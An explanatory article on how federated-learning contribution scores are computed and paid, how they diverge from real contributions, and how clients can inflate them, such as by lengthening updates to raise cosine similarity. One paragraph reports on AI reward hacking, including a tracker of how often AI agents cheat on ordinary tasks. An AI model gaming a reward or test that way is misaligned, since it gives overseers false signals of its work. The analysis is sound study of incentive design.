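# How clients can game contribution scores in federated learning, and what has been tried against it

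## How are federated clients scored and paid?

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model without handing over their data. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model. A client can be a phone, a hospital, a bank or an anonymous machine on an open network. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are good training data but that few owners would want to copy to a data centre.

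Companies, including competitors, have since used the method together. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) cites MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project that brought rival pharmaceutical firms together. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of insurers who jointly train a model of financial risk and then have to agree on how to split the earnings.

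One way to split the payment among clients is by contribution score, a number the server computes to estimate how much each client helped. Because the server cannot look at the clients' data, it measures a proxy for their help, such as a gain in accuracy, and payment depends on that proxy. A client can therefore earn more either by helping more or by gaming the score, which means raising it without helping the model proportionately.

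### One round of training

Most federated systems run some version of the loop that McMahan and colleagues called federated averaging. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and broadcasts the current model to them. Each of these clients makes several passes over its own data, adjusting the model as it goes, and ends up with a local model w(k). The difference between w(k) and the model it received is the client's update. The server then takes a weighted average of the local models:

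new model = Σ [n(k) / n] × w(k)

Here n(k) is the number of training examples that client k holds, and n is the total over the clients in that round. A client with 6,000 examples has ten times the weight in the average of a client with 600. The next round starts from the new model.

Because the data never leave the client, n(k), the number of training examples on client k, is normally whatever the client reports. The averaging also works without knowing who sent which update. McMahan and colleagues counted this as a privacy advantage and suggested that updates could travel through an anonymising network such as Tor. Scoring, however, usually requires the server to know which client sent each update.

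### Why anyone would pay clients unequally

Plain federated averaging rewards all clients equally, since they all download the same model. In *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2021), Xu, Lyu and colleagues object that this discourages clients from sending better updates when they could. In *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning* (2024), Chen, Li and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns as much for contributing its January transactions as for contributing the whole first quarter. The firm has no reason to add February and March, even if those months would improve the model.

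The complaint is strongest when a few clients each hold a lot of data. Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) note in *FedRandom* that joining a federation costs money and that members may expect compensation for it. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) raises a further problem when clients are competitors, which is that a firm that spent heavily on good data sees its rivals get the same model. Equal pay per client would be even worse in an open network because it would attract free riders, clients that collect rewards while doing little or no training.

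### Scores that test a model

Many scores start from a utility function v, which measures the quality of the model that a group of clients produces. Usually v is accuracy or loss on a validation set, which the server keeps for testing and does not train on. Suppose there are three clients, A, B and C, and v is the number of accuracy points above some baseline.

| Group | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
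|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 20 | 20 | 10 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 34 |

Clients A and B have overlapping data. Each adds 20 points alone, but together they add only 24, so 16 of those points could have come from either client. Client C has different data, which adds 10 points regardless of which other clients take part.

The simplest score of this sort is the accuracy of the client's own model:

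score(i) = v({i})

That gives A and B 20 each and C 10. The server needs each client's update and a validation set, and it tests one model per client. Chen and colleagues warn that the method undervalues a client with a small amount of unusual data, because such a client does badly on common cases when tested alone but may still improve the joint model a lot. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) add in *ACE* that having a clean validation set is itself a strong assumption.

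The leave-one-out score compares the full group N with the same group minus one client:

score(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

For A this is 34 − 30 = 4, for B it is also 4, and for C it is 34 − 24 = 10. This still takes little computation, since it needs only the full model and one extra model per client. In practice, the server can leave a client's update out of the average instead of retraining from scratch.

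Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a coalition's gains. It doesn't assume that the client being scored always joins last. A client's Shapley value is the utility it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the clients could join.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 4 | 10 |
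| B, A, C | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 12 | 12 | 10 |

As a formula for n clients:

score(i) = (1/n) Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out client i. Dividing by C(n − 1, |S|), the number of groups of that size among the other clients, gives each group size equal weight.

The three scores differ for A and B because of the 16 points they share. Own-model accuracy counts these points twice, once for each client, so the scores add up to 50 although the joint model gained only 34. Leave-one-out credits them to neither client, because when one is removed the other still supplies them. A and B each get only the 4 points that no other client supplies, and the scores add up to 18. The Shapley value splits the shared points equally, so A and B each get 4 + 8 = 12, and the scores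 add up to 34.

Leave-one-out is a fair measure of what the server would lose if A dropped out. It looks odd as a basis for pay, since A and B together account for 24 of the 34 points but are credited with only 8. Two hospitals with similar patients would each be scored as almost dispensable, whatever the quality of their records.

### What the Shapley value costs, and the shortcuts

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the utility of every group of clients, and n clients form 2ⁿ groups. Ten clients form 1,024 groups, and thirty form over a billion. Under the literal definition, the clients would also have to train a separate model for each group, which nobody does at scale.

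Wang and colleagues proposed the federated Shapley value, or FedSV, which scores each round separately. The server already has the updates from the m clients it picked for the round, so it can add any subset of those updates to the current model, test the result, and apply the Shapley formula to that round's gains. This requires no extra training or communication from the clients. A client's final score is the sum of its round scores, with zero for any round in which the server did not pick it. The server still has up to 2ᵐ combinations to test each round, though sampling random orders of clients reduces this to roughly m log m.

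With this shortcut, a group's utility in round 40 no longer measures what those clients could have achieved by themselves, because the model they start from already contains everyone's earlier work. Two clients with identical data can also finish with different totals if the server happened to pick one of them in the early rounds, when accuracy climbs fastest. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) warns that FedSV may introduce unfairness. Wang and colleagues consider some sensitivity to timing a merit, arguing that data used late in training often has less influence.

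Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, went after the remaining cost. With ten clients and the MNIST set of handwritten digits, they found that an earlier per-round method spent about 98.5% of its scoring time testing rebuilt models. Their own method therefore avoids tests that are unlikely to matter:

- It skips a whole round if the global model barely improved.
- Within a round, it stops working through an order of clients once the remaining gain is small.
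- It rotates clients through the front positions of the sampled orders, because whoever comes first tends to get a large gain.

When clients held equal amounts of similarly distributed data, the method ran 7.4 times faster than the fastest alternative. Its estimates stayed within 0.01 of the exact values in four of five settings. The exception was the non-IID setting, where clients held different mixes of digits. Most real consortia also have non-IID data.

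### Scores that need no test

A server may have no validation set, or the clients may not agree on one. It can then fall back on self-reports, and pay by the number of examples each client says it holds:

score(i) = n(i)

Scoring clients by the amount of data they report requires no extra computation. Chen and colleagues consider data quantity usable when all clients' data come from the same distribution and no client behaves strategically. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, argue that under any scheme based on self-reports, a rational client would report the best possible figures and skip the training. Secure hardware that verifies what a device has run might help, but they doubt that it suits phones and small sensors.

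A similarity score uses the updates themselves. Write u(i) for client i's update and u for the combined update of all clients. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

score(i) = u(i) · u / (‖u(i)‖ ‖u‖)

The cosine between a client's update and the full update is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. Xu, Lyu and colleagues derived this score from the Shapley value, using the cosine between a group's update and the full update as the group's utility. They showed that one comparison per client approximates the resulting Shapley value with a bounded error, under conditions on the size and alignment of the updates. In an illustration with five clients holding 600 digit images each, three clients had 20%, 40% and 60% of their labels corrupted. Their average scores were 0.194, 0.088 and 0.043, while the two clean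 clients scored 0.331 and 0.342. This is a good ranking for a measure that takes little computation, but the set-up assumes honest clients, and corrupted labels are an easy kind of low quality to detect.

Scoring clients by cosine assumes that agreeing with the group is the same as helping it. Liu and colleagues doubt this for non-IID data, where a client with information the others lack can be worth more than one that repeats what they have. C in the example has such information. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) adds that two models can point in much the same direction and still behave very differently, and that the combined update is a poor reference for comparison if it includes bad updates.

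Divergence scores turn the comparison round and measure how far a client lies from a reference, with a smaller distance earning a higher score. One version is the inverse of the straight-line distance between the client's parameters and those of the global model:

score(i) = 1 / ‖w(i) − w‖

Other versions compare predictions, for instance through the cross-entropy between the client's model and the global model on a validation set, or compare a summary of the client's data with a target distribution. Chen and colleagues point out that parameter distances are noisy because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce different parameters. Some schemes average over rounds to reduce this noise. Pejo and colleagues describe the ADP score, which rises as the running mean of 1 minus the cosine falls.

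| Score | What the server needs | Work for n clients |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported data size | The client's word | Almost none |
| Own-model accuracy | Each update, a validation set | n model tests a round |
| Leave-one-out | Each update, a validation set | n + 1 model tests a round |
| Exact Shapley value | A trained model for every group, a validation set | 2ⁿ trainings and tests |
| FedSV, exact | Each update, a validation set | Up to 2ⁿ model tests a round |
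| GTG-Shapley | Each update, a validation set | Between about log n and n log n model tests a round |
| Cosine similarity | Each update | n vector comparisons a round |
| Distance or divergence | Each update, plus a validation set if it compares predictions | n comparisons a round |

Every method in the table except self-reports requires individual updates, which many federations deliberately hide. Updates can leak details of the data behind them, so a consortium of hospitals may use secure aggregation, cryptography that shows the server only the sum. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues examine which scores can still be computed under this restriction. The server has the model from before and after the round. Only client i can subtract its own update from the total and test the remainder, so leave-one-out scoring is possible only if each client scores itself.

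### From score to reward

The most direct reward is money from a fixed budget, in proportion to the score:

payment(i) = budget × score(i) / sum of all scores

The choice of score greatly changes how 3,400 euros is split among A, B and C, even though the data and the final model are the same in every row.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-model accuracy (20, 20, 10) | €1,360 | €1,360 | €680 |
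| Leave-one-out (4, 4, 10) | €756 | €756 | €1,889 |
| Shapley value (12, 12, 10) | €1,200 | €1,200 | €1,000 |

When the budget is fixed, a client that raises its score takes money from the other clients. Suppose the server pays by own-model accuracy and A raises its score from 20 to 30 while nothing else changes. A's share goes from 40% to 50%, B's falls from 40% to 33%, and C's from 20% to 17%. A gains 340 euros, and B and C together lose the same amount. Xu, Jiang and colleagues describe the same effect among banks that share the profit from a joint model. A also gains if B's score drops. The operator runs the scoring but pays the same total either way, so it loses no money when a score is wrong. If it paid a fixed price per point instead, it would bear the loss, because it would owe A for ten extra points that A may not have earned.

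Payment does not have to be proportional to score. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) also describes threshold schemes, which pay only clients above a set score to discourage free riders. Under these schemes, a client just below the threshold gains a lot from a small rise in score.

The server can reward clients with better or worse copies of the model instead of money. In *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020), a client's reputation determines how much of the combined update it can download. Xu, Lyu and colleagues set the smallest components of the combined update to zero before sending it to each client, and zero out more of them for clients with lower scores. In their five-client illustration, the three clients with corrupted labels lost 34.9%, 67.6% and 83.0% of the components, while the two with clean labels lost 3.5% and 1.1%. They prefer this to money partly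 because there is no obvious way to price an update.

Unlike money, a model can be copied, so the server can give out rewards that add up to more than the joint model is worth. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020), the top scorer gets the full model and the others get copies whose quality is scaled to their scores. In the example, Shapley scores would give A and B the full 34-point model and C a copy worth about 28 points. Leave-one-out scores would give C the full model and A and B copies worth 13.6 points. A and B could each reach 20 by training alone, so both would do better to leave. The paper deals with this kind of problem by raising the scores to a power before scaling, which can pull the lower rewards up towards the top one. Clients still compete where rewards are scaled relative to the best score, as they are for Xu, Lyu and colleagues, because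 a client that pushes its own score above everyone else's makes the other copies worse.

A high score can also help a client get selected for the next round. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley estimates to choose which clients train next. Its server picks clients at random in some rounds, to avoid repeatedly choosing high scorers and never using rare but useful data. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026) lists a similar method, FairFedCS, that sets the odds of selection by reputation, past participation and contribution. Selection is itself worth money under a per-round score such as FedSV, because a client earns nothing for a round it sits out.

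Open networks can pay in crypto tokens, which a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) releases once the score is computed. The score then has to be quick to compute and cannot depend on one trusted server that gathers everything. Witt and colleagues designed their score around these requirements. If the network issues a fixed number of tokens per round, payments are calculated as they are for a fixed budget.

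### What the Shapley axioms cover

The Shapley value has the best claim to be fair of these scores, because it is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of four axioms.

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the utility of the full group, with nothing left over.
- **Symmetry:** two clients that add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- **Null player:** a client that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
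- **Additivity:** if the utility is the sum of two measures, each client's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

Efficiency is the axiom that matters most in practice when there is a fixed sum to divide. Leave-one-out fails it, since its scores total only 18 out of 34. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues think additivity matters little in federated learning, where updates interact and build on one another.

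All four axioms are about dividing a given set of utilities. They do not cover how the utilities are obtained, and that choice can change the scores a good deal even when every client is honest. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that the ranking of clients shifts dramatically when the utility measures fairness or robustness instead of accuracy. Pejo and colleagues found that scores change substantially with the server's rule for combining updates.

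A rule is incentive compatible if honest behaviour is each client's best strategy under stated assumptions. No Shapley axiom requires this. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) observes that reward schemes typically take the metric as fixed and work only on the allocation. In the example, A's 12 points follow from seven utilities, which the server measured on the updates that A, B and C chose to send. If A sends a different update, four of the seven can change, and the formula will divide the new numbers just as fairly as the old ones. The axioms also don't define who counts as a client, so the formula counts a hospital that registers twice as two hospitals.

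## Why can a high score come apart from a real contribution?

The purpose of paying for contributions is to get a model that works well in use, for instance on next year's patients. But the server can only base payments on how the model does on the validation set, a limited number of examples that someone chose in advance. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* distinguishes welfare (W), the model's quality on the whole population it will serve, from the metric (M), which is whatever the server computes from its evaluation data and uses to set payments.

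M is imprecise even when everyone is honest. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 validation examples right, the standard error of that accuracy is about 0.95 percentage points. The difference between two models tested on the same examples is a little more precise. If adding a client changes whether the model is right on 5% of the examples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points. In a federation of twenty clients, many will improve accuracy by less than that.

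The validation set can also be unrepresentative, and making it larger doesn't fix that. If children make up 2% of its patients but 15% of the patients the model will be used on, a clinic with paediatric records will get too low a score.

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* defines metric gaming as a change in one client's behaviour that raises M while W stays the same or falls, and it uses the ratio of the two changes to build an index of how manipulable a scheme is. Many cases are milder than this, with the client raising both M and W but raising M much more. Also, M describes the joint model, while a client's reward depends on its own share of the credit, which can grow even if the joint model's accuracy doesn't change.

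### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once policymakers try to use it to guide policy. Goodhart's law now refers more broadly to the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and who accepts anything with M above a threshold. A server that pays every client above a certain score is in the same position, with the client's real contribution as G and the score as M.

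Random error alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If the score M is the real contribution G plus noise, the clients with the highest scores tend to be those that contributed a lot and were also lucky. Suppose real contributions and measurement errors both follow bell curves of the same width. Then a client that scores two points above average has contributed, on average, only one point more than the average client. Shapley estimates have this problem because they change from one training run to the next. In five-client experiments by Pejo and colleagues, a client's share of the credit was typically around 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03 between runs, so a bonus for the top client would often go to a lucky one.

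Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates it as the easiest of the four to deal with, using Bayes' rule. A server would do this by moving each score part of the way towards the average, and further when the scores are noisier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They proved that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that long tails, where very large errors are more common, make the strong form more likely. A score with occasional huge errors is therefore a greater concern for a server than one with constant small errors, because the huge errors end up at the top of the ranking.

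Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. For example, Chen and colleagues found that cosine similarity was a strong substitute for accuracy in Shapley calculations when all eight clients were honest. It became much less reliable when two of the eight flipped labels in 80% of their data, because the combined update was then a poor guide to the right direction. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change in regime. Cosine similarity also misleads at the top of its scale. Among ordinary clients, a higher cosine often goes with cleaner labels, but if a client's cosine is exactly 1, the server could drop its update without changing the direction of the combined update.

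Causal Goodhart occurs when two things are correlated but raising one does not raise the other. Hospitals with more records usually contribute more, because treating more patients produces both more records and more information. Chen and colleagues found that data quantity was a good substitute for accuracy when clients held the same kind of data in different amounts. Suppose a consortium therefore asks each hospital for at least 10,000 records, and one hospital reaches that number by exporting every follow-up visit as a separate record. The hospital hasn't lied, but its data still cover the same patients. When Chen and colleagues had one client copy some of its own records, the average change in its Shapley value was about zero.

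Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, whereupon people bred cobras to kill. The reward created the motive. They write this as a sum:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

A bank that joins a federation without being paid may only want a good fraud model. Once the server pays per point, the bank also wants a high score, and the two goals may require different updates. Pejo and colleagues, for example, constructed updates that raise the sender's own score or lower a rival's. A client with this motive can also exploit the other three mechanisms, for instance by padding its record count, and corrections for random error don't work when the client chooses the error.

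### A client with two uses for its effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in employment. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills the tests cover. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own rating.

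A similar small model shows what happens in a federation. A client puts effort a into real training, such as cleaning its records, and effort b into tricks that raise only its score. Its score is a + kb, where k is the number of points gained per unit of b, while the joint model improves by a. The effort costs the client (a² + b²)/2, so each additional unit of a or b costs more than the last. The server pays the client p per point.

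client's profit = p(a + kb) − (a² + b²)/2

One more unit of real effort brings in p and costs a, so the client stops at a = p. One more unit of trickery brings in pk and costs b, so the client stops at b = pk. This gives:

score = p + pk² = p(1 + k²)

model gain = p

With p = 1 and k = 2, the client scores 5 points, four of them from tricks, and the model gains 1. The client receives 5, spends 2.5 on effort and keeps 2.5.

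| Pay per point, p | Points per trick, k | Real effort | Trick effort | Score | Model gain | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the pay rate p doubles both kinds of effort, so the server pays four times as much for twice the gain. The ratio of score to gain stays at 5 because it equals 1 + k², which doesn't depend on p. Only a lower k can improve it. At the original rate, cutting k from 2 to 1 reduces the bill from 5 to 2 and leaves the model gain unchanged. *misaligned agents* (2026), a paper about managers' pay, likewise warns that stronger incentives on a poorly measured task make gaming worse.

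The model also gives a best rate of pay. Suppose each unit of model gain is worth 1 to the federation as a whole, including the client. Payments only move money around inside the federation, so its surplus is the value of the gain minus the cost of the effort:

surplus = p − p²(1 + k²)/2

At p = 1 and k = 2, the surplus is −1.5, which is worse than with no payments. The best rate is p = 1/(1 + k²), or 0.2 when k = 2, which gives a surplus of 0.1. If tricks had no effect on the score, the best rate would be 1 and the surplus 0.5. The payment rate should therefore be low when a score is easy to game.

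This result holds even if clients don't mind risk. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective generally falls short of the ideal even without risk aversion, which economists had often used to explain weak incentives.

Holmstrom and Milgrom went further and showed that a fixed wage can be best. A fixed wage could suit a consortium of hospitals that all want to use the model and would train it anyway, but not an open network, where free riders could collect the wage without contributing.

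The model above may understate the harm to the server because it treats the costs of a and b as separate, so trickery never reduces real work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that all tasks draw on the same limited attention. If the cost is (a + b)²/2 instead, the client puts all its effort into whichever activity earns more per unit. With p = 1 and k = 2, the client chooses b = 2 and a = 0, which gives a score of 4 and a model gain of zero. Most clients are probably somewhere in between, since training and trickery take up the same engineers' time but don't always use the same computers.

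The model also assumes that tricks are harmless. If each unit of trickery harms the joint model by h, the gain becomes p(1 − hk). With k = 2 and h = 0.6, the gain is −0.2p, so higher pay makes the joint model worse.

AI researchers use the term reward hacking for a similar problem in a single AI system. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks two ways of behaving in the opposite order to the true reward. Their example is a robot whose owner wants three rooms clean but rewards only the attic, so that cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning both other rooms. They found that very few proxies are unhackable, though *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their standard too restrictive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not study deliberate manipulation because the models it tested were too weak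 for it. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* was measuring how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison with federated learning is limited because a developer who finds reward hacking can retrain the system, while a federation's server can only change the terms it offers. Its clients are firms or people who had their own interests before the server offered them anything. They fund their own work, compete for the same budget, may collude, and can leave.

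### Scores when every client is honest

Scores can also be wrong when no client is gaming them. Pejo and colleagues trained a small image classifier with five clients on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and repeated each set-up ten times. They compared GTG-Shapley, computed from the model's loss, with ADP, the running similarity score. They rescaled both so that the five clients' scores add up to 1 and an equal share is 0.2.

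In one experiment, the clients held very different amounts of data and different mixes of classes. The mean scores with ordinary federated averaging were as follows.

| Client | Share of data | ADP | GTG-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.1% | 0.556 | 0.187 |
| 1 | 18.5% | 0.170 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 14.0% | 0.128 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.091 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0.054 | 0.198 |

ADP's scores closely match each client's share of the data. This is probably partly due to the averaging, because a client with half the data has half the weight in the combined update, so its own update is likely to resemble the combined one. GTG-Shapley gives each client roughly a fifth of the total score, and the client with half the data gets the least. Pejo and colleagues suggest that ADP measures quantity here and GTG-Shapley measures quality.

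Their experiment with label noise casts doubt on the second half of that claim. They gave the five clients similar data, then randomly replaced a fraction of each client's labels, rising from none for client 1 to all for client 5. The table includes ADP under Krum, a robust aggregation rule that takes the single update closest to its neighbours as the new global model.

| Client | Labels replaced | ADP, averaging | ADP, Krum | GTG-Shapley, averaging |
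|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.193 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.206 | 0.192 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.218 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.173 | 0.212 | 0.189 |

Label quality fell from client 1, whose labels were clean, to client 5, whose labels were completely random, but the GTG-Shapley scores did not fall with it. The score was highest for client 4, which had three-quarters of its labels replaced, and the differences between clients were about as large as the variation between runs. Pejo and colleagues call the pattern arbitrary. With a budget of 1,000 euros, client 1 would earn 203 euros and client 5 would earn 189. The near-equal scores in the first experiment may simply mean that GTG-Shapley could not distinguish the clients.

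Under averaging, ADP ranked the clients correctly, but the gaps between them were small given how much their quality differed. Client 5 still got 80% of what client 1 got. Under Krum, the ranking was nearly reversed, and the two clients with the worst labels got the most. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum has difficulty finding a good update when almost every client has some bad labels. Since Krum keeps only one update, the similarity score then measures how closely each client's update resembles the one Krum picked.

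They also tried three other aggregation rules:

- FedProx adds a penalty during local training that keeps each client's model close to the global one.
- FedNova adjusts for how much local training each client did.
- Zeno tests each update on trusted data and drops the lowest scorers.

Under label noise, ADP scores followed roughly the same pattern with all three rules, although Zeno slightly changed the order of the cleaner clients. In the experiment with unequal data, most clients' ADP scores under FedProx and FedNova were statistically different from those under plain averaging, but the mean scores changed by at most 0.001, so payments would barely change. GTG-Shapley scores changed more. Client 2 scored 0.187 under plain averaging and 0.215 under FedProx, a difference of 28 euros out of 1,000. The score varies by about as much between repeats of the same set-up, so it is hard to say how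 much of the difference is due to the rule.

Robust aggregation can also make a harmful client look useful. In a separate test, client 5 flipped its labels to damage the model. Its mean GTG-Shapley score was 0.192 under averaging and 0.210 under Zeno, where it scored highest of the five clients. Pejo and colleagues explain that Zeno weakened the bad update so much that it did no visible harm in the groups that GTG-Shapley tests. ADP gave this client the lowest score under every aggregation rule they tried. The differences in GTG-Shapley are again small compared with the noise, but operators who use robust aggregation shouldn't assume that harmful clients will also get low scores.

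### Does averaging over many runs help?

If the choice of aggregation rule affects pay, clients have a reason to argue for the rule that favours them. Geimer and colleagues treat each rule's scores as a noisy sample of an underlying true contribution and propose averaging the samples. Running eight different rules gives eight samples, and each further sample requires another rule. Their method, FedRandom, instead picks one of five rules at random in every round, so the server can produce any number of samples by repeating the whole process.

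The FedRandom study compared 30 FedRandom runs with the eight separate rules in 324 scenarios on four image datasets. FedRandom's scores varied less in 94% of the scenarios. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the average standard deviation of a client's share fell from 0.057 to 0.005, equivalent to a fall from 57 euros to 5 euros on a budget of 1,000 euros.

Some of this improvement is expected, because every FedRandom run mixes the same five rules over many rounds, so the runs should resemble one another more than eight different rules do. Consistent scores can also be wrong, since averaging doesn't remove an error that all the runs share. Geimer and colleagues therefore also measured the distance from a ground truth, and FedRandom came closer to it in 85% of scenarios. But their ground truth was the size of each client's dataset, which is another proxy and ignores data quality. The method also takes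 a lot of computation, since clients must train again for every extra run. That might be acceptable for a few companies dividing a large sum, but probably not for thousands of phones.

### Judging a score without knowing the right answer

Chen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe a client's true contribution, so they test scores by removing clients. After scoring every client, they remove the one with the highest score, train a model on the remaining clients' data, measure its accuracy, and repeat. If the highest-scoring clients are the most valuable, accuracy should fall quickly.

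They ran this test mainly with eight clients, on five datasets that included census records and credit-card transactions. The results depended on how the clients' data differed:

| Score | Same kind of data, different amounts | Different mixes of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Best overall | Best overall |
| Own-model accuracy | Nearly as good as Shapley | Moderate |
| Leave-one-out | Slightly better than random removal | Moderate |

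When clients had similar data, leave-one-out did badly for the same reason that it undervalued A and B in the three-client example. Own-model accuracy did well in that case because a client with more data of the same kind trains a better model alone and also contributes more to the joint one. Sampling only some of the groups made the Shapley value less effective.

The Shapley value did best in this comparison, but GTG-Shapley, which approximates it, did poorly for Pejo and colleagues. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for every group of clients, which is feasible with eight clients and small datasets. GTG-Shapley reuses the updates from a single training run and skips many of the tests. The two experiments also used different data and models, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the shortcut. A federation that cites the Shapley value's good results should still check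 which version it is running.

The removal test has limits too. It measures accuracy on a test set, so it can't reveal that the test set is unrepresentative. It also mostly checks how a score ranks the clients. If two scores rank them in the same order, they do equally well on the test, even if one gives the top client ten times as much as the next and the other gives it 10% more, which would lead to very different payments.

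### Paying for more than accuracy

A server may want a model that is also fair and hard to fool. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* computes GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out scores with four different utility functions. Besides accuracy, these are:

- **fairness:** whether the model gives a certain prediction equally often inside and outside a protected group;
- **reliability:** how often predictions stay the same when random noise is added to the input;
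- **resilience:** how often correct predictions survive a deliberate attempt to change them with small alterations to the input.

The experiments used census data, CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews, with 4 or 20 clients. With 20 clients, the rank correlation between the accuracy-based GTG-Shapley score and each of the other scores was between −0.1 and 0.1, so a client's rank on accuracy barely predicted its rank on fairness or robustness. With 4 clients, some correlations were larger. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, the correlation between accuracy and resilience was −0.39, so the clients that helped accuracy most tended to rank lower on resilience. The joint model showed a similar pattern, with its accuracy rising while its reliability and resilience fell from around 0.9 after the first round to between 0.05 and 0.3. Paying clients for accuracy alone would in this case reward updates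 that made the model more fragile.

The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because noisy scores correlate weakly even if the real contributions agree, and the paper reports that most of its scores had high variance. The correlations with 4 clients could instead be misleadingly strong, since chance can easily reorder a ranking of four. The results are a good reason to measure fairness and robustness separately, but they don't establish that a client's contributions to them are independent of its contribution to accuracy.

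A server that wants to pay for several criteria can score each one separately and add the scores with whatever weights the members agree on, because the Shapley value satisfies the additivity axiom. Choosing the weights is harder, and each criterion is another proxy that clients can game. A model that gives the same answer for every input gets perfect scores for fairness, reliability and resilience as the paper defines them, because its predictions never differ between groups and never change. If the weight on accuracy is too low, a client could earn money by making the model less responsive to its inputs.

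## How can a client raise a similarity or divergence score?

A similarity score compares a client's update with the combined update. The client has some influence over both, because it chooses its own update and the server averages that update into the combined one. The server also has to send out the current model before each round, so a client can see how the model changed in earlier rounds and guess how it will change next.

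Averaging gives each client some credit for agreeing with itself. Write the combined update as u = Σ α(j) × u(j), where α(j) is client j's weight in the average. The numerator of client i's cosine is then:

u(i) · u = α(i) ‖u(i)‖² + Σ α(j) u(i) · u(j)

The sum measures how much client i agrees with the other clients. The term before the sum is client i's agreement with itself, which is positive whatever the update contains and grows with the square of the update's length.

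### Sending a longer update

Suppose two equally weighted clients send the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each client's cosine with it is 0.71. If the second client sends (0, 3) instead, the average becomes (0.5, 1.5). The second client's cosine rises to 0.95 and the first client's falls to 0.32. If a budget of 1,000 euros is split in proportion to the cosines, the second client now gets 750 euros instead of 500, although its update points the same way and contains no new information. If the server weights clients by the amount of data they report, the second client could get the same result by claiming three times as many examples.

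The first study of attacks on contribution scores was ACE, which Xu, Jiang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024. It includes two propositions about scaling:

- Multiplying an update by a factor c of 1 or more never lowers its cosine with the combined update. The extra length adds (c − 1) × α(i) × u(i) to the combined update, which tilts it towards the client.
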